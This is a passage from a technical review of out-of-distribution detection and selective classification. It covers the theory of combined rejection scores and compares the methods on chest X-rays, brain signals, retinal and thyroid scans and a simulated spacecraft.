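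s(x) = r(x) + (a·t / (1 − a)) · p_OOD(x) / p_ID(x)

and the filter rejects inputs with a high score. Here r(x) is the chance that the answer is wrong if the input is familiar, which is 1 minus a perfectly calibrated confidence. The ratio is the ideal OOD score from the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The formula comes from weighing the mistakes a rejection prevents against the familiar inputs it rejects. Rejecting inputs like x prevents errors in proportion to r(x)·p_ID(x) and prevents outliers from being accepted in proportion to p_OOD(x). It also counts toward the limit on rejected familiar inputs, in proportion to p_ID(x). The filter should therefore reject the inputs that prevent the most mistakes per familiar input rejected. Dividing both benefits by p_ID(x) gives the two parts of the score, r(x) and p_OOD(x)/p_ID(x).

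With a = 0.5 and t = 0.95, the ratio has a weight of 0.95. Three invented films show the effect.

| Film | r(x) | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear familiar film | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Ambiguous familiar film | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Fracture with high confidence | 0.05 | 3 | 2.90 |

A cut-off of 0.3 rejects the last two films. Confidence alone would accept the fracture, and the ratio alone would accept the ambiguous film.

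Franc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can learn this filter to arbitrary accuracy from familiar data alone for every kind of outlier. The same familiar data are compatible with many kinds of outlier, which require different filters. This result supports the objection by Li and colleagues, but it doesn't rule out methods that make correct assumptions about the outliers.

They therefore estimate the ratio from a second set of unlabelled inputs, which a hospital could record while the system is running. A classifier learns to distinguish this mixed stream from the original training data, and a correction accounts for the familiar inputs in the stream. The table shows the weighted sum of errors and accepted outliers for an ImageNet network, averaged over t, where lower is better.

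| Score | Classes similar to ImageNet's | Wildlife | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 17.5% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Estimated ratio | 14.3% | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| SIRC with both | 14.3% | 8.0% | 10.5% |
| Weighted sum of both | 6.4% | 4.2% | 4.4% |

Adding the two scores cut the loss by more than half compared with either score alone. But the setting was favourable, because half of the unlabelled stream was outliers from the same dataset as the test outliers. A hospital where one X-ray in a hundred shows a fracture would have far fewer examples to learn from.

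*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (2023) gives one version of such a filter for developers who have only familiar data and another for those who also have a sample of outliers. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) compares the distribution of correctly classified inputs with that of misclassified ones, without distinguishing between kinds of shift.

### Unified uncertainty calibration

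Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, combine the two kinds of uncertainty as probabilities. Common practice first checks whether an input looks too unusual and, if it does not, classifies it. They object that this can reject an unusual input that is easy to classify, that every rejection has total confidence, and that nothing corrects a poor novelty score. Their method replaces the two steps with one:

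1. Compute a novelty score u(x) on held-out familiar inputs, and find the 5% with the highest scores.
2. Relabel these inputs as an extra class, "unknown".
3. Learn a function that turns u(x) into a logit for this class, using the ordinary classification loss.
4. Apply softmax to all the logits together, and reject the input if "unknown" is the most probable class.

Suppose the cardiomegaly film and the fracture film from the running example both get an "unknown" logit of 1.2. The cardiomegaly film's other logits are 2.0 and 0.5, which give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.13, with 0.27 for "unknown", and the system answers "cardiomegaly". The fracture film's other logits are 1.1 and 0.7, which give probabilities of 0.36 and 0.24, with 0.40 for "unknown", and the system rejects it. A cut-off on novelty alone would treat the two films the same way.

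The table compares the methods on ImageNet, with u(x) based on the maximum logit. On the outlier datasets, an error means the system accepted the image.

| Test images | Error: two steps | Error: unified | ECE: two steps | ECE: unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 25.2% | 25.4% | 6.2% | 5.6% |
| Corrupted | 67.7% | 68.2% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| Classes similar to ImageNet's | 84.8% | 83.1% | 51.8% | 49.4% |
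| Wildlife | 51.8% | 48.3% | 22.6% | 17.3% |
| Textures | 52.9% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 25.7% |

The unified method accepted fewer outliers but made slightly more errors on familiar and corrupted images. Its probabilities were still badly calibrated on outliers from similar classes, with an ECE of about 49%. The "unknown" class contains only unusual familiar images, so its probability can be reliable for real outliers only if they resemble those images.

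### Responses from 2025 and 2026

Later papers have mostly accepted Li and colleagues' distinction. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites it as a reason not to judge epistemic uncertainty by OOD detection, though it still reports OOD results for interested readers. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) still uses OOD detection as a test, without claiming to resolve the problem, and points out that its method compares each new input with the training data.

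*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls the argument complementary to its own finding that a benchmark can exaggerate the problem. One near-OOD benchmark counted a class from the training data as an outlier. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911, so a very poor result does not always reflect a limit of the method.

*When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) studied networks trained on partly mislabelled data and found that their low-confidence mistakes on familiar images, which made up 93.2% of all mistakes, overlapped with outliers. An OOD benchmark penalises a filter for rejecting these mistakes, although a user would want them rejected. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) found that using confidence together with a separate OOD score worked better than using one score, with larger gains on far OOD than on near OOD.

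Density models may also be more useful than Li and colleagues suggest. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that, for recordings of brain activity, generative models and classifier-based scores guarded against different failures, and combining them protected against both.

### Where the two sides agree

Both sides count a confident answer to an X-ray of a fracture as a failure, and both think a system should keep working when familiar classes merely look different. Li and colleagues would rather have a network classify images from another hospital correctly than flag them, and Jaeger and colleagues give no credit for rejecting a correct answer.

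They differ on ambiguous familiar inputs, and whether that difference matters depends on what the filter is for. If rejected films go to a radiologist who will read them anyway, it hardly matters whether a film was ambiguous or unfamiliar. But a hospital may want to collect unfamiliar films to train a new class, or to find out whether a new disease or machine has appeared. Ambiguous films would then make the unfamiliar ones hard to find, and the objection by Li and colleagues applies in full.

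The reply applies only to rejections that prevent a wrong answer. If a network is right about 60% of the films it labels with a confidence of 0.6, rejecting them all discards more right answers than wrong ones. This is even clearer with ImageNet photographs that have several valid labels, because a network that divides its probability equally between two of them has a confidence of 0.5 even though either answer would be acceptable.

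The two standards can give very different results. In the earlier example with 1% fractures, fewer than one in ten rejected films showed a fracture, but about half of the rejections prevented a wrong answer. The fractures that the filter accepted are failures by either standard.

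## Studies on medical and other field data

Most of the comparisons so far used photographs of everyday objects, with other photographs as the outliers. Unfamiliar inputs in a hospital are usually near OOD, so a method that does well on photographs may do badly on them. Berger and colleagues, who supplied the fracture films in the running example, tested this by running the same methods on a standard image benchmark and on chest X-rays.

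### From photographs to chest X-rays

The image benchmark used CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and house numbers as the outliers. The X-rays came from CheXpert, a public collection. The easier X-ray task was the running example, with fractures as the outliers. In the harder task, the network distinguished lung opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) from pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), and the outliers were fractures and pneumonia. Berger and colleagues excluded X-rays that showed both a familiar and an unfamiliar condition. The table gives the AUROC, averaged over three training runs.

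| Method | CIFAR-10, house numbers | X-rays, easier task | X-rays, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, confidence | 0.939 | 0.678 | 0.458 |
| Dropout, confidence | 0.956 | 0.696 | 0.519 |
| Deep ensemble, confidence | 0.960 | 0.704 | 0.445 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.984 | 0.580 | 0.526 |
| ODIN | 0.964 | 0.841 | 0.862 |
| ODIN, perturbation only | 0.968 | 0.841 | 0.865 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 0.951 | 0.678 | 0.444 |

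The first three methods ranked in the same order in the easier X-ray task, though all three did far worse than on photographs. In the harder task, the ensemble classified familiar films slightly better than the single network (76.9% against 75.8%) but came last at detecting outliers. Both models had an AUROC below 0.5, so they usually gave outliers higher confidence than familiar films. If averaging mainly removes noise, an ensemble should do slightly worse here, because it makes a misleading score more consistent. But dropout also averages, and its AUROC went up. With only three runs, differences this small may be due to chance.

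The choice of outliers may explain part of the failure. Pneumonia often appears on an X-ray as a lung opacity, so the network may have detected real signs of a class it was trained on. The benchmark scores "lung opacity" as a wrong answer for a pneumonia X-ray, but a radiologist might call that label incomplete.

The Mahalanobis distance ranked first on photographs but last in the easier X-ray task. Berger and colleagues suspected that the number of dimensions was the cause, since they computed the distance from about 401,000 activations for the X-rays and 41,000 for CIFAR-10. Pooling the activations lowered the AUROC further, from 0.60 to about 0.55, so dimensionality was not the main cause. A two-dimensional map of the features suggested a simpler explanation, that the fracture X-rays overlapped heavily with the familiar films. They also tried DUQ, but its training was unstable and it reached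 only 0.833 on CIFAR-10.

### Why ODIN did better on the X-rays

ODIN changes the film before scoring it. It works out how each pixel affects the confidence, shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence, and runs the altered film through the network:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log confidence)

With two classes, let d be the lead of the larger logit. For a small ε, the lead after the change is approximately

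d̃ ≈ d + ε · Σᵢ |∂d/∂xᵢ|

The sum measures how strongly the output responds to the pixels, so ODIN's score contains information that plain confidence lacks. This information helps if the output responds more strongly to familiar films than to unfamiliar ones, as ODIN assumes. In the feature maps of Berger and colleagues, the perturbation moved the two familiar classes further apart, although fractures still overlapped with pneumothorax. This result fits the explanation but does not prove it.

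In an invented example, a familiar film has a lead of 1.5 and a fracture film has a lead of 2.0, so plain confidence wrongly ranks the fracture film higher. The perturbation adds 6 to the familiar film's lead and 3 to the fracture film's lead.

| Score | Familiar film | Fracture film |
|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 0.818 | 0.881 |
| After the perturbation, T = 1 | 0.9994 | 0.9933 |
| After the perturbation, T = 5 | 0.818 | 0.731 |
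| After the perturbation, T = 1,000 | 0.5019 | 0.5013 |

The perturbation corrects the order of the confidences, and the temperature then changes only their spacing, as it always does with two classes. Berger and colleagues' calibration curves followed the same pattern. The original network was reasonably well calibrated until the perturbation raised its confidences. A temperature of 1,000, which they had also used for CIFAR-10, made it underconfident, while a temperature of 5 restored good calibration. The AUROC was the same at every temperature. In the example, any threshold between 0.74 and 0.81 works at T = 5, but at T = 1,000 the threshold must be between 0.5013 and 0.5019.

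In the harder task, temperature scaling alone changed the AUROC from 0.458 to 0.444, which should be impossible with two classes. Rounding of very high confidences could again be the reason.

Even ODIN would let many fracture films through. If the scores of familiar and fracture films followed two Gaussians with the same variance, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar films would also accept about 59% of fracture films at ODIN's AUROC of 0.841, and about 84% at the single network's 0.678.

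### Brain signals

In a brain–computer interface, electrodes on the scalp record a person's brain activity, and a classifier predicts which of a few movements the person is imagining. The system then carries out a command, such as moving a cursor. If the person imagines a movement that the classifier was not trained on, any command the system carries out in response is wrong.

Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, tested filters for this case on three public datasets with four classes each. In the second dataset, people performed the movements instead of imagining them. For each person, they trained a network on three classes and used the fourth as the outlier, repeating this so that each class was the outlier once. Dropout used 50 passes, and the ensembles had five members. The table shows the median AUROC.

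| Method | 9 people | 12 people, real movement | 62 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, softmax | 0.547 | 0.545 | 0.665 |
| Single network, energy | 0.530 | 0.543 | 0.673 |
| Dropout | 0.597 | 0.737 | 0.679 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.542 | 0.580 | 0.686 |
| DDU (feature density) | 0.519 | 0.504 | 0.489 |
| DUQ (distance to class centres) | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.463 |
| Distance to nearest training examples | 0.547 | 0.528 | 0.625 |

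This ranking is quite different from the one on photographs. Dropout made little difference or did harm in the 2026 image benchmarks, but it was significantly better than every other method when Mulder and colleagues pooled the datasets. The ensemble was not significantly better than a single network. DDU had come close to the ensemble or beaten it on CIFAR-10, but here DDU and DUQ did significantly worse than all the other methods, and both were below chance on the largest dataset.

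Mulder and colleagues attribute the low scores to noise in the recordings. Familiar signals are often ambiguous, so the network can be less certain about them than about an unfamiliar movement. Noise also makes it hard to learn the tight feature clusters that DDU and DUQ need. The team simplified DDU and DUQ so that all the methods had the same base network, but versions closer to the originals did not detect outliers significantly better.

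Detection was better for people whose familiar movements the network classified well. On the largest dataset, the rank correlation between detection and classification performance was 0.83 for dropout and 0.75 for the ensemble. Exceptions included people with a classification AUROC of 0.95 for whom detection was worse than chance. A developer would therefore have to test the filter separately for each user.

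On the largest dataset, the filter detected rest and movements of both hands as outliers more easily than movements of one hand, so testing it only on rest would overstate how well it works.

### Passing uncertain eye scans to a doctor

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) trained networks to decide whether a scan shows moderate or worse disease. They then set aside the scans with the most uncertain predictions, as if referring them to a doctor, and measured accuracy on the rest.

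They tested two kinds of shift. In the first, they trained on about 35,000 scans from the United States and tested on 2,929 scans from India, taken with different equipment. In the second, they trained only on scans with at most moderate disease and tested on severe cases. Every scan has a correct label, so both are covariate shifts. The table shows accuracy with no scans passed on and with half passed on. Each ensemble had three members.

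| Method | US: none | US: half | India: none | India: half | Severe: none | Severe: half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 74.4% | 93.2% |
| Dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 86.8% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 99.5% |
| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 87.5% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 89.8% |
| Variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 84.1% | 92.1% | 71.5% | 86.7% |
| Ensemble of variational networks | 87.8% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 93.7% | 73.5% | 87.4% |

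On American scans, every method's uncertainty estimates were useful for choosing which scans to set aside. On Indian scans, setting aside the most uncertain half raised the single network's accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points, little better than setting aside scans at random. Variational inference, which had the lowest accuracy on American scans, gained 8 points. On severe cases, dropout was clearly best, and the deep ensemble gained less than the single network.

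Calibration on American scans did not predict which filter would work in India. Dropout had an ECE of 3% and the ensemble of variational networks 6%, yet referring half of the Indian scans raised accuracy by 1.3 points for dropout and 6.7 points for the ensemble. An ordinary check of diagnostic quality would not have revealed the problem either, because on the Indian scans nearly all the methods met the British health service's minimum standard of 85% sensitivity (the share of diseased eyes found) and 80% specificity (the share of healthy eyes cleared). Accuracy and filtering both improved when Band and colleagues used a few hundred Indian scans to choose the training settings, without training on them.

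They also measured how well uncertainty separated familiar scans from shifted ones, and for severe cases the ranking was almost reversed. The last row of the next table is for an ensemble that uses another form of variational inference.

| Method | AUROC for detecting severe cases as OOD | Accuracy on severe cases, half passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 0.349 | 99.5% |
| Single network | 0.440 | 93.2% |
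| Deep ensemble | 0.568 | 89.8% |
| Ensemble of radial variational networks | 0.797 | 58.0% |

Severe cases usually show the same signs as moderate ones, only more strongly. A network that recognises them is right to be confident, but its confidence lowers the AUROC. The best "detector" in the table was uncertain about severe cases largely because it could not diagnose them. This is the strongest example from field data of why an OOD benchmark is the wrong test when unfamiliar inputs have correct answers.

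The AUROC for detecting Indian scans was below 0.5 for 10 of the 12 methods tested, meaning that the networks tended to be more certain about Indian scans than about American ones. Band and colleagues always referred a fixed share of each test set, so the threshold varied with the data. A clinic that kept the threshold from the American scans would probably have referred a smaller share of the Indian ones.

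Mardhani (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Last-Layer Adaptation of RETFound for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy Screening*, used a newer network, RETFound, a vision transformer pretrained on retinal images. Mardhani kept RETFound fixed and trained only small output layers, including one based on SNGP, on the Indian collection that Band and colleagues had used as the unfamiliar data. On 366 validation scans, the SNGP-based layer missed three diseased eyes. Passing on the most uncertain 20% of scans for review caught all three.

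The same layer failed on scans from another public collection, DDR, where it missed 616 of about 844 diseased eyes. Sending the most uncertain 20% of scans to a doctor caught 97 of the missed cases, or 16%, while sending a random 20% would have caught about 20%. ECE rose from 2.9% to 21.7%. A variational output layer trained on DDR missed 129 diseased eyes, and sending the 20% of scans with the lowest confidence to a doctor caught 57 of them, or 44%. Selecting the 20% by mutual information instead caught 46.

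A screening program can also avoid missed cases by calling an eye diseased at a much lower probability, which Mardhani tests as a control. On DDR, an ordinary temperature-scaled output layer missed no cases at a threshold of 0.03, but it flagged 928 of about 1,034 healthy eyes. A count of missed cases therefore means little without the number of false alarms or referrals.

### Keeping the threshold fixed

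Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, came closer to real use by fixing every threshold before testing on a second dataset. They trained five networks on ultrasound images of thyroid nodules, which are lumps that can be benign or malignant. They calibrated each network with vector scaling, a relative of temperature scaling that has separate constants for each class. The system then works as follows:

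1. If the mutual information between the members is above a threshold, the image goes to a radiologist.
2. Otherwise, if the averaged probability of malignancy is below a lower threshold, the system suggests no biopsy.
3. If the probability is above an upper threshold, the system recommends a biopsy.
4. If it lies between the two, the image goes to a radiologist.

They chose the probability thresholds on held-out images so that at least 98% of the nodules cleared without a biopsy were benign and at least 95% of those sent for one were malignant. On new images from the same dataset, these figures averaged 97.8% and 95.1%. The system sent 31% of images to the radiologist and cleared 14 of 3,574 malignant nodules.

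The thresholds were unstable, which these averages don't show. Sadib and colleagues repeated the procedure on five splits of the data, and the lower threshold ranged from 0.010 to 0.378. Within one split, it ranged from 0.009 to 0.266 when they resampled the held-out images. Few images have a low probability of malignancy, so one or two malignant ones among them can shift the threshold a lot.

The thresholds also depended on how common cancer was. In the training dataset, 71.5% of nodules were malignant. If 5% of nodules were malignant, and the system recommended biopsy for the same proportions of malignant and benign nodules as before, the share of its biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules would fall from 95% to 29%.

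To test the system on the second dataset, they trained a new ensemble on the first dataset and changed nothing afterwards. ECE was 19.0%, compared with 1.4% in the internal tests, and the AUROC for telling malignant from benign nodules was 0.787, compared with 0.938. The system sent 83.7% of images to the radiologist. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 31%, because they had set this version to let only 50% of familiar images past the first step, instead of 80%. Even so, 83.7% is well above the 50% that the first step alone would send to the radiologist if the images were familiar.

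The thyroid filter failed more safely than the retinal one because it passed most of the unfamiliar images to a person. However, it saved little work, since only about one image in six received an automatic suggestion.

The ensemble's disagreement, measured by mutual information, was again a weaker score than its confidence. Averaged over all thresholds, the error rate on accepted images from the first dataset was 3.1% with confidence and 4.5% with mutual information. Sadib and colleagues kept mutual information as the main score because they wanted to study disagreement.

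### Good rankings and late alarms

Tests on a simulated spacecraft clearly show that a detector's AUROC can differ from its performance at a threshold. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) took a program that had learned to land the craft by trial and error, and compared how eight detectors handled nine kinds of fault introduced partway through its flights. None of the detectors uses a classifier's confidence, so the results bear on thresholds in general and not on the choice between single networks and ensembles.

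The detector with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, predicts the craft's next position and motion and scores the prediction error. It was also the slowest to raise an alarm, taking 272 steps on average out of a possible 334. A detector based on simple statistics of the recent flight had an AUROC of 0.839 and took 49 steps. The first detector's threshold was its highest score on held-out normal flights. During a fault, its score was usually higher than at the same moment of a normal flight, which is enough for a good AUROC, but it often stayed below the threshold until late in the flight.

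False-alarm rates also differed between cases with almost the same AUROC. Mittag and colleagues set each threshold to catch 95% of the faulty moments and measured the share of normal moments that exceeded it. They call this share FPR95, a term that means something different for image filters. The best detector for a change in the craft's dynamics had an AUROC of 0.927 and a false-alarm rate of 17%, while the best detector for a stuck engine control had an AUROC of 0.919 and a false-alarm rate of 51%.

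Data recorded over time can also inflate the AUROC. One detector of faults in flights reached 0.901 when moments after a fault began were compared with moments before it. But its score also rises during normal flights, and its AUROC was 0.539 when faulty flights were compared with normal flights at the same moments. A hospital could make the same mistake by comparing familiar films from last year with unfamiliar ones from this year.

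One response is to score detectors only at false-alarm rates that users would tolerate. *FAIR Universe Weak Lensing ML Uncertainty Challenge* (Dai, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a competition on simulated maps of matter in the universe. The score is the average share of outliers caught at false-alarm rates between 0.1% and 5%. A method based on a standard cosmological statistic scored 0.21, and two simple neural-network methods scored 0.11 and 0.13. In an earlier phase of the competition, however, neural networks had been better than the same statistic at estimating properties of the universe from familiar maps.

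### Evidence from systems in use

There is little evidence from deployed filters. All the medical and brain-signal studies above used recorded public datasets. Mardhani states that the retinal work is not a deployment study, and Sadib and colleagues built a prototype but did not test it in a clinic. The language-model tests described earlier also used benchmarks, and the one on chat models tested the detection of wrong answers, not unfamiliar requests.

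Field data supply near-OOD inputs that a real system could encounter, such as a fracture on a chest X-ray or an unplanned movement. But the datasets are few and overlap. Both retinal studies use the same Indian collection, and both X-ray tasks come from CheXpert. The studies also repeated training only a few times, with three runs for each X-ray result and six for each retinal result from a single network. Band and colleagues drew their ensembles of three from the same six networks, so the ensembles were not independent.

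Researchers also decided in advance which inputs would be unfamiliar and how many to include. The X-ray tests contained more outliers than familiar films, 7,200 against 4,300 in the easier task. The share of outliers is probably far smaller in a working hospital. To measure it, someone would have to label a random sample of all incoming films, including those the filter accepts.
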